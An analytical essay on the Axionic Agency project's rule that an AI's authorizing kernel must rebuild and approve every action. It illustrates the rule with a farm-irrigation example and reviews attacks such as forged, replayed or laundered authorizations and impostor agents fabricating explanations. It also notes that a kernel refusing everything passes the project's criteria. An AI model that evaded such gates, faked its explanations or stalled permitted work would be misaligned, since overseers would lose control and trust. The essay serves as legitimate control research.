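# Local authority over actuation and the definition of agency as a causal right to change the world

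## What it means to have authority over an action

Agency, in the broadest philosophical sense, is the capacity to act. Philosophers usually distinguish an agent from a mere cause by its desires and beliefs. Some recent writers on artificial intelligence propose using control instead. On their view, the agent is whatever has the power to allow an effect to happen, regardless of what it wants or understands. The two approaches give different results when a machine has more than one part.

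On a farm with automatic irrigation, a planning program on a rented server reads the soil sensors and the weather forecast and sends the message "open valve 3 for 40 minutes". A controller in the pump house checks the message against its own rules about the tank level and how long any valve may stay open, approves it, and switches on the current that opens the valve. The farm manager stands beside the main shut-off the whole time and leaves it alone. The grower, who is asleep, wants the beans watered.

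On the farm, "who opened the valve?" has no single answer until the person asking says which role they mean, because different parties fill different roles. The planner computed the plan, and the grower wanted the result. The valve could not move without the controller's approval, so the controller could have stopped the water by refusing. The manager could also have stopped it. When somebody waters beans with a can, one person fills all these roles, so nobody needs to distinguish them.

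### Actuation, authority and delegation

An actuation is an output of a system that changes something outside it, such as a valve opening or a payment leaving an account. Actuation authority is the power to cause an actuation without needing anyone else's authorization. In ordinary speech "authority" suggests rank or a legitimate office. The technical sense carries no such suggestion, as Wu, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Who Can Make the Action Happen?*, make explicit: for them authority is a power that changes which outcomes are reachable, and it implies nothing about legitimacy. A thief with the pump-house key has it. (The three work for a Chinese security company, Havenlon, and their paper is a preprint without peer review that takes a Havenlon protocol as its main worked case. The definitions stand or fall without the company's product.)

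Wu and colleagues break what a workflow diagram shows as one arrow into five steps. Someone proposes a request; someone approves it; a command goes out towards the equipment; the command reaches a point where it can still be refused; and the change happens or fails to happen. On the farm, the planner proposes the request, and the controller approves it and sends the command. If the manager then closes the shut-off, the beans stay dry even though the controller approved the request, because approval and the change are separate steps.

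In their definition, a group of parties has "execution authority" over an action when it can cause the action without needing a decision from anyone outside it. The group is minimal if no smaller group inside it could do the same. Leaving the manager aside, if the controller opens valves only in response to a message, the minimal group is the planner and the controller together, since neither can water the beans alone. If the controller also has its own timer, it is a minimal group by itself. If it has no timer but the planner's operators have the password for updating its software, they can rewrite its rules so that every message passes. The planner's side is then sufficient by itself, although the pump house looks the same.

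This test is stricter than the definition of actuation authority given above. The controller without a timer needs a message from the planner, but a message is not an authorization, so the controller can have actuation authority while sharing execution authority with the planner. Wu and colleagues hold that an outside party contributes authority if it can still accept or refuse, which seems to put a manager who can use the shut-off into every one of the groups. Actuation authority, by contrast, depends only on the approvals that the action needs, and the manager gave none.

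A causal model makes such comparisons exact. It is a set of variables with arrows for direct influence, and its use is to work out what would happen if somebody set one variable from outside. Five yes-or-no variables will do for the farm: P (the planner sends its message), R (the message fits the controller's rules), A (the controller approves), S (the manager closes the shut-off) and V (water flows through valve 3). Two rules connect them:

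A = P and R

V = A and not S

On the night in question, P, R, A and V are all "yes" and S is "no". If P is set to "no", A and V also become "no". If A is set to "no" and P stays at "yes", V still becomes "no". The planner and the controller therefore count equally if the test is whether the water would have flowed without a given contribution. They differ when A is fixed independently of P, because water flows if A is "yes" and P is "no", but not if A is "no" and P is "yes". Once the approval is fixed, the plan makes no further difference, and neither does the grower's wish, which affects the valve only through the plan. Closing the shut-off stops the water whatever else happens, but leaving it open does not start the flow.

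Actuation authority refers to A's position in this diagram, which does not depend on how carefully the controller checks. Without R, the controller approves every message it receives, and the two settings give the same results.

Delegation means letting another process decide or act with one's own authority. In well-run systems, the delegate receives only part of that authority. The Decentralized Identity Foundation's *Governance of Delegated Authority Problem Space Report*, an editor's draft, calls this narrowing "attenuation". For example, the grower might let the planner run only valves 1 to 4, at night, for at most an hour. *Proof-of-Continuity* (2026), a paper on how authority passes along chains of programs, expresses the same idea in set notation. If C₀ is the set of things the original requester may cause, each later set Cᵢ₊₁ must be a subset of the one before it, Cᵢ, so no privilege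 can be added partway along the chain. If C₀ holds only the permission to convert a certain file, no later program in that chain can gain permission to write to it.

The same paper distinguishes what a requester may cause from what the requester may do directly. A payment gateway moves a customer's money although the customer has no direct power over the bank's systems, and the delegation is legitimate because the customer was entitled to cause the payment. "Authority" here means an entitlement, which Wu and colleagues exclude from their use of the word, and the two uses are easy to confuse.

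Delegation can also happen without being announced. Suppose the planner sends a finished, signed command and the controller passes it straight to the valve. The log lists the controller as the source of the command, but the planner made the decision. If the controller instead treats the message as plain data, then builds and approves its own command, it has used the message as advice and kept its authority. The proposal to locate agents by their control over effects distinguishes these cases with a rule, P2′, which requires every executed actuation to trace causally to an authorization made inside the agent.

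### The view that the proposal departs from

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* traces the contemporary debate to work by Elizabeth Anscombe in 1957 and Donald Davidson in 1963. Davidson laid the groundwork for what philosophers now call the standard theory of action. On this theory, behaviour is action when the agent's beliefs, desires or intentions cause it in the right way. These mental states must make sense of the behaviour from the agent's point of view, typically by supplying a goal and a means to it. Unintended results can still be things the agent does. If someone intentionally turns on a light and this alerts a burglar, they have also alerted the burglar. The words "in the right way" exclude flukes. Suppose a grower means to open a valve, trembles at the thought of the water bill and knocks the lever open by accident. The grower has the right intention and gets the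 right result, but the connection between them is wrong. An agent is a being organised so that such mental states would cause the corresponding movements. On the farm, agency therefore depends on having mental states such as beliefs and desires, not on the fact that the valve needed the controller's approval. The grower has beliefs and desires, the controller presumably has none, and one could argue about the planner.

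### Where the proposal comes from

The blog post *Authority Without Delegation* and its formal companion paper, *Axionic Agency VI.4*, subtitled "Sovereign Actuation Non-Delegability Under Adversarial Pressure", make the most explicit case for starting from authority. Both come from Axionic Agency, a project of David McFadzean. The index of the *Axio Archive* dates the post to 31 December 2025. Ten days earlier, the project had announced a research group, the *Axionic Agency Lab*, to study when a system counts as an agent. The lab's stated scope excludes methods for teaching values to machines, human oversight, public policy and ethical theory.

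Searches did not find the originals of the post or the paper, which the archive places on axionic.org, so this account of both relies on the archive's reading notes. Morningstar, an AI agent that describes itself as an engineer at a company called Archetech, keeps the notes. Neither note lists an author, but the notes on two neighbouring papers, *The Axionic Commitments* (23 December 2025) and *Sovereignty Under Adversarial Pressure* (16 January 2026), both list David McFadzean and ChatGPT 5.2, a version of OpenAI's chatbot. It is reasonable to infer that the same pair wrote the post and its companion paper.

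The notes on the formal papers may not be fully reliable. In *Axionic Papers*, the index to the notes, Morningstar describes them as working notes that include interpretations, refers readers to the Lab for the authoritative texts, and puts the time spent on 78 papers at about three days plus eight hours. *Axionic Agency Research* adds that they represent the understanding of "an AI studying the framework". The notes are also sometimes inconsistent. The series that contains the companion paper is called "Verification & Validation" in the index but "Governance and Coordination" in the note on the paper itself. The label P5 stands for the integrity of the authorizing component in the note on *Axionic Agency VI.3*, the preceding paper, but in the *Axionic Agency FAQ* it stands for the requirement that an agent treat its own choices as open. Some of these inconsistencies may come from the original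 papers.

The project calls the authorizing component, the part of a system that must approve every actuation, the "kernel", but it uses the word inconsistently. In the note on *Axionic Agency VI.3*, the kernel is one of three parts of an experimental system, along with an actuator that executes actions and an environment that supplies observations and rewards. On the farm, these would be the approving routine in the controller, the motor on the valve, and the field. In the *Axionic Agency FAQ*, the kernel is a set of constraints on how an agent may change itself, not a module. The argument about actuation needs the first meaning, because a message can only go through or around a component of the machine.

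The two notes give nearly the same account of the post and the companion paper. The post's first question, ahead of any about values or intentions, is who is structurally responsible for the actions that reach the world. "Structurally" means by the causal layout of the system, so the answer depends on whose authorization produced the effect, regardless of what anybody meant by it. The companion paper gives a test for this. A process has actuation authority if it can cause execution in the environment without the kernel first rebuilding the action and authorizing it. The planner, for example, would have actuation authority if its message could reach the valve motor without the controller first rebuilding and authorizing the action. The test suits processes outside the kernel better than the kernel itself, whose authority is what remains when no outside process passes.

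McFadzean does not claim in the post to solve alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to do what people want), define values or guarantee safety. The companion paper specifies that the result does not show that the kernel's choices are desirable, that nothing can corrupt its internal logic, or that delegation is impossible in every conceivable architecture. If the controller approves a bad plan and floods the beans, the framework attributes the flood to the controller but does not help prevent it.

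The phrase that makes this a candidate definition of agency, "causal right to make world change", is less clearly sourced than the rest. It appears in the archive's note on the post, under a heading for commentary, where Morningstar describes a shift from "metaphysical agency (intention, understanding)" to "implemented authority". The wording may be McFadzean's or Morningstar's own.

Elsewhere the project requires much more of an agent. Under *The Axionic Commitments*, an agent must author its state transitions "according to an internal evaluative structure". *From Power to Agency* (2026), posted two weeks after *Authority Without Delegation*, lists an authority kernel as one of four components, along with a semantic interface, a compiler and an audit. By its account, if a designer can remove any of them without the whole system collapsing, the agency was never real. Current language models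 don't meet the standard in the *Axionic Agency FAQ* because they lack lasting commitments that bind what they do next. The controller in the pump house wouldn't meet it either, but it still has actuation authority over valve 3.

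## The argument that actuation authority can be kept local

An inspector checking that the pump-house controller alone decides when the farm's valves open might find that every opening in the log carries the controller's name and stays within its limits. *Axionic Agency VI.4* describes four ways in which such a log could be accurate even though the decisions were made elsewhere. The controller could copy the planner's whole watering policy word for word and run it. It could forward a command that the planner had signed in advance. It could accept the planner's schedule for the week and only start each item at the right hour. Or it could store the planner's recommendation in compressed form, such as "schedule 7", and expand it at night. In each case the valves open exactly as they would if the controller had made the decisions itself, so the inspector can't tell the difference. *Authority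 Without Delegation* calls a system in this position a "conduit".

A machine can end up letting an outside planner make its decisions without anybody intending it. If the planner is faster or better than the controller, a system that engineers have tuned for good harvests will do better by deferring to the planner. *Axionic Agency VI.3* argues that adversaries in general need no malice, because pressure to optimize is enough. The *Axionic Agency FAQ* describes a wider "laundering problem", in which a system appears to obey a constraint while a subprocess violates it, or reinterprets the constraint until it forbids nothing.

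The companion paper defines delegation by whether something from outside can reach execution unchanged, rather than by whether the controller understood or endorsed the plan before acting. It rejects every rule of the latter kind because a capable optimizer can satisfy the rule while control moves elsewhere. *Axionic Agency VI.2 — Anchored Causal Verification (ACV)*, an earlier paper in the series, gives more detailed reasons. Different internal processes can produce the same output. A stored answer can pass an evaluation even though the system never ran the computation it claims to have run, and a coherent explanation can come from a separate process that composed it afterwards.

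This is good engineering advice, since a rule that nobody can check is a poor safeguard, but it is weaker as a claim about what delegation is. Murder differs from accident even when a defendant's intent is hard to prove. Likewise, there may be a real difference between a controller that weighs a plan and one that approves it without weighing it, whether or not a protocol can detect it. Four examples are also not enough to show that *every* such rule fails. Somebody could try looking inside the system instead of at its outputs, but *Axionic Agency VI.3* excludes that option by stipulating that enforcement must not depend on inspecting internal representations.

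### P2′ and the definition behind it

P2′, which traces every executed actuation to an authorization made inside the authorizing component, has a second clause: no outside process may supply actuation authority, directly or indirectly, without breaking the component's rules about which actions are admissible. (The label is no help. In the FAQ, P2 stands for continuity between an agent's evaluation and its later action. In *Key Concepts*, the archive's glossary, it stands for a ban on reinterpretations that make predictions worse.)

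The second clause relies on the paper's test for actuation authority, which is whether something can cause execution without the component first rebuilding and authorizing the action. The test covers objects as well as processes, so a signed command stored in a file can have actuation authority even though the file does nothing by itself. Outside influence, recommendation and computation are still permitted, even if the planner does all the reasoning.

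Applied to the four cases, the rule is more lenient than the paper's motivation suggests. It excludes the pre-signed command, which would work at the valve without any authorization from the controller. It allows the week's schedule if the controller rebuilds and authorizes each item, and "schedule 7" if the controller itself expands it into a record it can read. The outputs of the copied policy are proposals like any others when it runs next to the approving routine. But if the policy replaces that routine, it becomes the local authorization process, and P2′ does not exclude it. The rule also allows a controller to approve everything it receives.

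The test of whether an outside item "can survive to execution unchanged" also needs to be about the item's causal route rather than its content. Suppose the planner happens to write its message in exactly the format that the controller uses. The controller reads it and builds a new record with the same characters in the same order. The content has survived unchanged, but the message has not survived in the causal sense, because the valve responds to the controller's record and would have stayed shut without it. If the test were about content, P2′ would rule against the planner merely because its message matched the controller's format.

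Attenuation, the usual way to make delegation safe, doesn't satisfy P2′, because even a small grant is a violation if its holder can use it without the controller. *Position: AI Agents Need Authenticated Delegation* instead proposes to extend OAuth 2.0 and OpenID Connect, two standard protocols for access and login on the web, with credentials for AI agents, so that people can delegate authority to agents and audit the result. The two approaches could be combined, because P2′ rules out only a credential that opens the valve directly. A controller could read the credential as evidence that the grower wants the water on, then build and authorize its own command.

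### How recomposition works

Recomposition is supposed to stop outside items from bringing authority with them. It starts with the controller treating the incoming message as untrusted data, which it reads but never executes. A signature, a claim of urgency or the words "already approved" in the message cannot move the valve.

The controller has to copy the message before reading it. Otherwise the planner might be able to change the message in memory after the controller checks it but before the controller uses it, which security engineers call a time-of-check to time-of-use attack. If the copy contains only a pointer to where the planner stores the duration, the planner can still change the duration. The paper therefore requires a deep copy, which duplicates the values themselves, or some equivalent isolation for parsing, rebuilding and writing out the result.

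Parsing means sorting the text into fields that the controller knows, such as a valve number and a number of minutes. The controller rejects anything that doesn't fit, and it must not sign content that it cannot read. Suppose the planner sends an encrypted packet and asks for approval. A signature would cover whatever is inside, whether 40 minutes or 400, so in effect the planner would be choosing the duration under the controller's name. *From Power to Agency* accepts that this strictness confines authority to what the interface can express, inspect and audit. If the planner proposes "water until the soil looks right" and the format has no field for that, the controller rejects the proposal.

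*Sequence 12* (2026), the archive's summary of a series of posts on Axionic agency, describes a kernel that never interprets language. This appears to conflict with the companion paper, which forbids signing payloads whose "semantics" the kernel lacks. The two are consistent if "semantics" has the narrow sense programmers give it. The controller has to read the second field as a duration in minutes and check that 40 is less than 60, but it doesn't need any information about what the water is for.

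Next the controller builds a new record from the values it has read and discards the message. This prevents what the paper calls parser differentials, where two programs read the same text differently. For example, a message might give the duration twice, first as 40 and then as 90. Some programs keep the first value when a field occurs twice and others keep the last, so the controller could check 40 while the valve's electronics acted on 90. The new record has only one duration, so both use the same value.

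The record must then go into a canonical form, in which each action has exactly one spelling and no two actions share one. A controller usually signs a hash, a short fingerprint computed from the data, so an ambiguous spelling makes the authorization ambiguous too. Suppose a larger farm writes commands as the valve number followed directly by the minutes. Valve 11 for 40 minutes and valve 1 for 140 minutes both become 1140, so a signature on the harmless command would also fit the other. If the format always gives the valve two digits and the minutes three, the commands become 11040 and 01140, and a signature on one no longer fits the other.

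Binding ties the authorization to that record and to one occasion. *Axionic Agency VI.2* specifies a general scheme for this in four moves, which the farm could use with the valve's electronics as the verifier:

1. **Commit.** The controller fixes its record by handing over a commitment, C, such as a fingerprint that it cannot later match to a different record.
2. **Anchor.** The electronics answer with a fresh number, A, that nobody could have predicted.
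3. **Reveal.** The controller sends its output, O, with supporting material, W, that connects the output to both C and A.
4. **Verify.** The electronics run a fixed calculation, V(C, A, O, W), whose only results are "accept" and "reject".

*Axionic Agency VI.3* uses a simple version with a fresh number for each episode and a counter that only goes up. If the planner can predict the anchor, it can prepare matching material beforehand. The simple version also fails, in general, against an adversary who prepares many candidates and picks one after seeing the anchor. With four valves and whole-minute durations from 1 to 60, the farm has only 240 possible commands, so an adversary could prepare them all. The fresh number therefore mainly prevents the reuse of old authorizations on the farm, and preventing forgery depends on keeping the controller's signing key secret.

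In the last step, execution, the valve's electronics compare the record they receive with the authorization and switch on the current only if the two match.

### The argument, premise by premise

The companion paper's reasoning can be reconstructed as a short deduction. The numbering and wording of the premises are not the paper's own.

1. Actuators accept only an action that carries a matching authorization.
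2. Only the authorizing component can produce such an authorization.
3. The authorizing component authorizes only actions that it has itself rebuilt.

Let x be any action that an actuator has carried out. By premise 1, x carried a matching authorization, which by premise 2 came from the authorizing component. By premise 3, the component had rebuilt the action that the authorization covers, and that action is x because the authorization matches x. Since x could be any executed action, the component rebuilt and authorized all of them, so the first clause of P2′ holds throughout the system. The second clause follows by contradiction. If an outside item had actuation authority, it could cause an actuation that the component had not rebuilt and authorized, but the first clause rules out such actuations.

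Each premise rules out a different way to bypass local control. Without premise 1, the valve might open for an unsigned message. Without premise 2, the planner could sign its own commands. Without premise 3, the controller could sign the sealed packet.

"Matching" has to cover the occasion as well as the action. Suppose the planner keeps a copy of Monday's authorized command and sends it to the valve again on Tuesday. The authorization fits the action, and on Monday the controller did rebuild the action and produce the authorization. On a loose reading, all three premises would hold, but the beans would get water on Tuesday that the controller never approved for that day. The fresh numbers and counters prevent this reuse.

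Premise 1 must also cover every path to the effect. The farm's causal model contains the rule V = A and not S, so water flows only if the controller approves and the manager leaves the shut-off open. The argument amounts to the claim that a real system can have this structure, with every path from the planner to the valve running through A. A hand lever on the valve adds a path missing from the model.

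None of the premises refers to how clever the planner is, how little time the controller has or the consequences of a refusal. If they hold, the conclusion holds under any amount of pressure, so the paper's phrase "under adversarial pressure" adds nothing to the deduction. Pressure matters because it leads people or programs to break a premise. A grower who has lost a crop to a slow controller may ask an electrician to connect the planner directly to the valve, or may give the planner the signing key. *Blocking Delegation is an Anti-pattern*, a post on the Decentralized Identity Foundation's blog, warns that people respond to unconditional bans by working around them. *Authority Without Delegation* leaves open whether its rule can survive in a system that must respond in real time and depends on outside planning.

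### Forty minutes, then ninety

At ten in the evening the planner proposes 40 minutes for valve 3. The controller copies the message, reads the two values, checks that 40 is below its 60-minute limit, and writes the record 03040 with a number for tonight's watering. It signs the record's fingerprint and puts the record and the signed fingerprint in a queue for two in the morning. At one o'clock somebody gets into the queue and changes the record to 03090. At two the valve's electronics compute the altered record's fingerprint, find it doesn't match the signed one, and leave the valve shut.

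The 60-minute limit is a separate safeguard that the electronics do not check. They would also reject 50 or 30 minutes, because the controller signed neither. To get 90 minutes, the intruder needs a fresh authorization, which requires either the signing key, which nobody else has under premise 2, or the controller's approval, which the limit rules out. If the grower had set the limit at 120, the controller could have authorized 90 minutes without breaching P2′.

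Suppose the controller skips the copying and works on a message that the planner can still edit. It reads 40 and checks it against the limit. The planner then changes the number to 90 before the controller reads the message again to build its record. The controller writes 03090 and signs, and the valve stays open for 90 minutes. All three premises are still strictly true, because the controller authorized an action that it had rebuilt, but it had checked a different action. The copying requirement prevents this, but the premises do not include it. To include it, premise 3 would have to add that checking, rebuilding and authorizing all use the same isolated data.

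Even an unaltered record can go out of date. The Decentralized Identity Foundation's *Threat Model for Delegated Authority in AI-Mediated Systems* applies the time-of-check problem to governance, where the authority that somebody checked at the start may no longer exist at execution. Its question is whether the person behind a delegation can still redirect or revoke it when the action happens. If the tank runs low at midnight, or the grower changes her mind, the signature on 03040 still matches at two o'clock. Binding protects the record from alteration, but handling changes in the world requires an expiry time or a second check.

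### Whether the conclusion is true by construction

A critic could say that the argument assumes its conclusion. If the valve responds only to the controller's authorizations, then saying that it responds to nothing else adds nothing new. The conclusion of any valid deduction is already contained in its premises, so that alone is not a fault. But this conclusion is very close to the premises, and hardly anyone who doubted it would accept all three.

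The project's vocabulary makes the complaint easier to make. *Axionic Agency VI.3* calls its own rule "constitutive", meaning that it defines what counts as a valid actuation in the system, and describes an inadmissible action as a category error. Suppose a thief connects a battery to the motor of valve 3. If P2′ only defines valid actuations, the thief's watering isn't a valid actuation, so P2′ remains true while the field floods, and no event could ever refute it. If P2′ is a claim about everything that comes out of the valve, the thief's watering refutes it for this farm. Only the second reading is useful to the grower, and the phrase "any executed actuation" supports it.

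On that reading, the critic is right about the deduction, and the interesting question is whether a real system can meet the premises. *A Note on Verifiable Kernel Integrity* (2025), the archive's summary of a post from the day before *Authority Without Delegation*, offers a helpful comparison with memory safety and type safety in programming. A memory-safe language prevents a program from reading or writing outside its own memory, so it is trivially true that such a program never overwrites another program's data. Building a language that enforces this was hard, and the guarantee is worth having even though a memory-safe program can still compute the wrong answer. Likewise, "only authorized commands reach the valve" may be a truism about a well-built pump house, even if building one is a real achievement.

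The project can claim more of that achievement for some premises than for others. Its tests bear most directly on premise 1, and the companion paper reports that no outside item got through without recomposition. Premise 2 assumes that nobody steals the signing keys, as *Axionic Agency VI.3* openly states. This is a standard assumption in security, and *Key Concepts* similarly classes a compromise of the kernel as a matter of physical security. Premise 3 requires the authorizing component's program to work as intended. The tests include attacks on its parsing and copying, but the companion paper says it does not prove that the component's internal logic cannot be corrupted. The argument therefore replaces trust in a large and clever planner with trust in a key, a small program and the wiring, which is a real gain where the program can stay small.

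Recomposition works well for watering commands, which two numbers fully describe, and almost as well for payments. It works poorly for installing software or sending a long letter. The controller can copy the text, check that it contains only permitted characters, put it in canonical form and sign it. This technically counts as recomposition, but the controller still can't tell what the software does or what promises the letter contains. Rebuilding such actions is very close to the forwarding that the rule forbids. Requiring the controller to work out the consequences would make it as large as the planner and bring back the tests of understanding that the project set out to avoid. *Authority Without Delegation* leaves a version of this problem open when it asks for minimal criteria of "authorization" strict enough to expose hidden delegation and loose enough to let the system act at all.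 The prototype in *A Note on Verifiable Kernel Integrity* doesn't resolve the problem, because it ran in a deterministic toy environment and enforced only the boundary at which actions leave the system.

### The paper's disclaimers

*Axionic Agency VI.4* also denies that its result shows the authorizing component to be aligned with any objective. Its premises don't mention harm or purpose, so they can't support that claim or any claim that the component's choices are desirable. *Axionic Agency VI.3* says its own rule protects the "integrity of the pipe, not safety of the water". The paper's admission that delegation may remain possible in other architectures matters for systems with no separate authorizing component, such as a single neural network that turns sensor readings directly into motor currents. *Sequence 12* concedes that end-to-end networks don't naturally support a separable authority,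 so designers would have to add a gate before the argument could apply.

The paper also distinguishes accountability from independence. Under P2′ the component remains the "accountable author" of an action even if its criteria are trivial and it exercises poor judgment. In economics, Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole's *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (1997) draws a related distinction between the right to decide and effective control over decisions, which depends on who has the information. P2′ keeps approval in the pump house even if the planner holds all the information.

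The paper claims that non-delegable authority is necessary, though not sufficient, for an agent's identity over time, but its argument does not support this. None of the three premises concerns persistence, and a farm that installed a new controller every evening could still satisfy them every night. It is also not obvious that the condition is necessary, since people who give a relative power of attorney over their bank account let someone else move their money without asking, yet remain the same people.

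## What has been tested and what has been proved

The deduction behind P2′ depends on its three premises, and there are three ways to support the claim that they hold on a given farm. An engineer can give a design argument, using the drawings to explain why nothing reaches the valve except through the controller. The grower can run a test campaign, paying people to try to open the valve without approval and counting how often they succeed. Or a logician can write a mathematical model of the controller and prove that no sequence of inputs opens the valve without approval, with a computer program checking every step of the proof.

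A design argument can be flawless even if the system was not built as designed. A test campaign examines the system as built, but only against the attempts its testers thought of. A machine-checked proof covers every attempt that the model can express, possibly infinitely many, but nothing outside the model, such as an attacker who brings a separate power source. *Axionic Agency Research* describes the project's papers as having "proofs and theorems". For P2′ itself, the archive's notes contain a design argument and a test campaign but no machine-checked proof.

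### Kernel integrity, the result that P2′ assumes

P2′ builds on P5, an earlier rule from *Axionic Agency VI.3*. P5 requires every actuation to be causally attributable to a process that the kernel's rules admit. It governs how an action gets its authorization but not who supplies that authorization, which P2′ governs. Suppose the controller's rules accept any command that the planner has signed in advance, as long as the signature is genuine and the command is unused. Such a command satisfies P5, because its origin is verifiable and the rules admit it, but it breaks P2′.

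The kernel enforces P5 by blocking violations rather than penalizing them. If a grower fined the planner's operators for every unapproved valve opening, the operators would still water whenever the harvest was worth more than the fine. They can't make that choice if the valve stays shut. *Agency Under Pressure*, another post in the series, makes the more general claim that limits on what a system *can* do survive pressure that defeats limits on what it *should* do. The archive's summary does not specify how much pressure would break limits on what a system can do.

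The project tested P5 with a system that did not learn, plan, or represent values. Adversarial processes tried to reuse old authorizations, invent a history for an action afterwards, hide an action's origin, and exploit divisions within the kernel, but none got an action through. *A Note on Verifiable Kernel Integrity* describes a prototype in which a "pseudo" agent produced plausible records of compliance while trying to bypass the kernel. The agent never obtained permission for a forbidden action.

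*Axionic Agency VI.3* calls this an existence proof, which claims more than the tests can support. Such a proof would need an example of a system that no attack gets past, and building one system and trying four kinds of attack on it doesn't establish that it would withstand every attack. The result therefore belongs with the test campaigns.

The project also tested the verification protocol underneath P5 and reports a failure. *Axionic Agency VI.1 — Experimental Validation of Anchored Causal Verification* compared honest agents with impostors, which chose their actions by one process and made up explanations by another, in a small simulated grid of walls, hazards and objects. When the checking program had access to what the explanations referred to, every honest agent passed and every naive impostor failed. When the explanations were opaque to the checker, an impostor that kept its story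 consistent passed all the coherence checks. The experimenters then made each agent combine its report with a fresh random number at the moment of acting, and the checker detected that impostor too. This supports the project's view that a coherent explanation is weak evidence about what produced an action. The paper limits its claim to this deterministic world and one fixed way of mixing in the random number.

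### The tests of P2′

Refusing to delegate is easy for a component with unlimited time and ability, so *Axionic Agency VI.4* tested P2′ under five kinds of pressure:

- Outside optimizers performed better than the kernel.
- A late authorization counted as a failure.
- Proposals arrived at the worst possible moments.
- Conditions changed abruptly, so that stored strategies stopped working.
- Refusing a proposal carried a severe penalty.

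On the farm, this would mean a planner that has far more information about beans than the controller does, a frost alarm that leaves one second for a decision, messages that arrive while the controller is restarting, a sudden change in the weather, and a crop that dies if the controller rejects a request.

The adversaries used nine classes of attack. Some tried to carry an outside decision through to execution intact, others to reuse or forge authorizations, and others to exploit how the kernel reads and stores data. According to the paper, the kernel refused every attempt before execution, even when refusal was catastrophic. Under the same conditions, systems without P2′ let some attempts through.

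The comparison matters because blocking attacks that never work is not evidence that a system is secure. However, the paper doesn't describe the comparison systems, which limits what we can conclude. If they had no gate, their failure shows only that some gate is better than none. A system with P5 but without P2′ would be a better comparison because it would show how much P2′, the newer rule, adds.

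The pressure conditions also differ in how much they test. Deadlines and bad timing can expose real faults, because many systems let an action proceed when a check takes too long. A penalty for refusing can influence only a component that weighs penalties. If the P2′ kernel was as simple as the one in the P5 experiments, the penalty had essentially no effect on it. In that case its steadiness follows from its design, and the test adds little to what the engineers could have learned by reading the code.

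The archive's account doesn't include the number of runs or attempts, the success rate for the comparison systems, or any code. No replication by an outside group has turned up. The number of attempts matters even when none succeeds. If each attempt independently has the same probability p of getting through, the probability that all n attempts fail is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest p that leaves at least a 5% chance of this result is roughly 3/n. After 30 failed attempts, the true success rate could still be nearly 10%, and after 3,000 it could be as high as 0.1%. Without n, the claim about "every attempt" can't be used to calculate such a bound. Even with n, the bound would apply only to attempts like those in the test, and a real adversary will look for a different kind.

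*IX.4 — Structural Authority Resistance Under Composition and Pressure* (McFadzean and ChatGPT 5.2, 2026) reports a later experiment that does give counts. It tested whether a validator would act on false claims of authority, including claims assembled from individually valid parts. The paper reports 59 preregistered runs, with the design and success criteria fixed beforehand. The runs covered more than 41,000 bundles of credentials, and no invalid bundle had any effect. Under the heaviest load, 500 bundles per step, the slowest step took about 1.24 seconds, against a limit of 5, and valid requests still got through. If all 41,000 bundles had been independent forgeries, the 3/n rule would put the success rate of forgeries below about one in 14,000. The real bound is weaker because some of the bundles were valid, and forgeries that a program generates from a few templates are hardly independent.

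These runs tested a mechanism related to P2′ rather than P2′ itself, but they are still the best-documented evidence that a gate of this general type can distinguish valid authorizations from invalid ones under load. The paper's claims exclude stolen keys and ways around the enforcing layer, so the runs don't test the two premises that a thief would attack first.

### What pressure does to a system that refuses

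A valve with its power cable cut would pass every test of P2′, because it never executes anything unauthorized. Computer scientists distinguish safety properties, which require that nothing bad ever happens, from liveness properties, which require that something good eventually does. P2′ is purely a safety property. *X.2*, a later paper on a similar kernel, concedes that a system that refuses everything would meet its criteria. When the experimenters flooded that kernel with conflicting claims, it executed fewer than 1% of actions and still met the criteria.

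In January 2026, *VIII.5 — Sovereignty Under Adversarial Pressure* (McFadzean, 2026) tested whether pressure could change what an agent chose to do when the agent wasn't authorized to treat the pressure as a reason. The agent used the scheme introduced in *VIII.2 — Minimal Viable Reflective Agent* (McFadzean, 2026). It first writes a justification in a fixed format. A compiler that makes no inferences and repairs no mistakes turns the justification into constraints, which rule out some of the available actions. A separate selector, which can't see the justification, picks from the remaining actions. If the justification doesn't compile, the agent does nothing.

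The campaign applied four kinds of pressure in turn. The first was a visible reward signal that the agent could not cite in its justifications. One version rewarded going close to a forbidden boundary, and another rewarded delay. The campaign's clearest result is that the agent's choices didn't drift in either version, while a comparison agent's choices did under the same pressure.

The next test used commands phrased in the language of authority, some of them coercive or deceptive. Both agents obeyed 0% of the time, counting only steps where a justification had compiled. This result can't be attributed to the architecture, because the comparison agent resisted equally well. McFadzean classes it as a negative result about commands of this kind, with this model and these prompts.

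The third kind was bureaucratic friction: delays, repeated attempts and rejections. The preregistered measure, the correlation between friction and decisions, was confounded because heavy friction often stopped the agent altogether and the measure counted those stops as decisions. After correction, the correlation was −0.171 for the agent and −0.302 for the comparison agent, and again neither showed the predicted effect. McFadzean interprets these results as showing no positive drift. The correction was sensible, but the reported result rests on a measure chosen after the problem was found.

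Last came an adversary that adapted to the agent's behaviour. The experimenters paired each run with one in which they had neutralized the adversary but kept the pressure equally strong. They then estimated the mutual information between the adversary's moves, X, and the agent's choices, Y, which measures how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other:

I(X; Y) = Σ p(x, y) log [ p(x, y) / (p(x) p(y)) ]

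If the two are independent, p(x, y) equals p(x)p(y), so every logarithm is zero and so is the sum. But the sum is also zero if the adversary always makes the same move, because p(x) is then 1 and p(x, y) equals p(y). An early run had this defect, too few real choices, and some steps on which a fallback routine had acted in the agent's place, and it failed the campaign's validity checks. The final run had 280 steps with a genuine choice, about 57.5% of the total. Mutual information stayed below the threshold, and two of the 280 choices (about 0.7%) contained action errors.

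The figures that McFadzean gives for availability vary a great deal between the four:

| Pressure | Steps with a genuine choice | Steps ending in gridlock or a halt |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards | about 100% | about 0% |
| Commands | about 30–40% | about 60–70% |
| Friction (one profile) | about 60% | about 30–40% |
| Adaptive adversary (one profile) | about 57% | elevated, no figure given |

*Failure Modes of Pressure* (2026), a post explaining the campaign, concludes that pressure generally made the agent less available without changing its choices, with throughput falling by more than half as pressure rose. The table supports this for three of the four kinds of pressure, but the fourth, rewards, barely reduced throughput.

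Counting only the steps on which the agent had a real choice can also miss a serious failure. Suppose a controller under pressure makes the same sound decision as before whenever it acts, but now acts on only four nights out of ten. The count would show no change in its choices, but the beans would still die. An attacker who wanted that outcome could stall the controller instead of redirecting it. The campaign partly addresses this with a check on whether its adaptive adversary had engineered the gridlock, and the reported result is that it had not. For a frost alarm or a medical device, though, "blocked but not bent" may not be reassuring, and the post raises the question of how the design would handle emergencies where speed is a legitimate reason.

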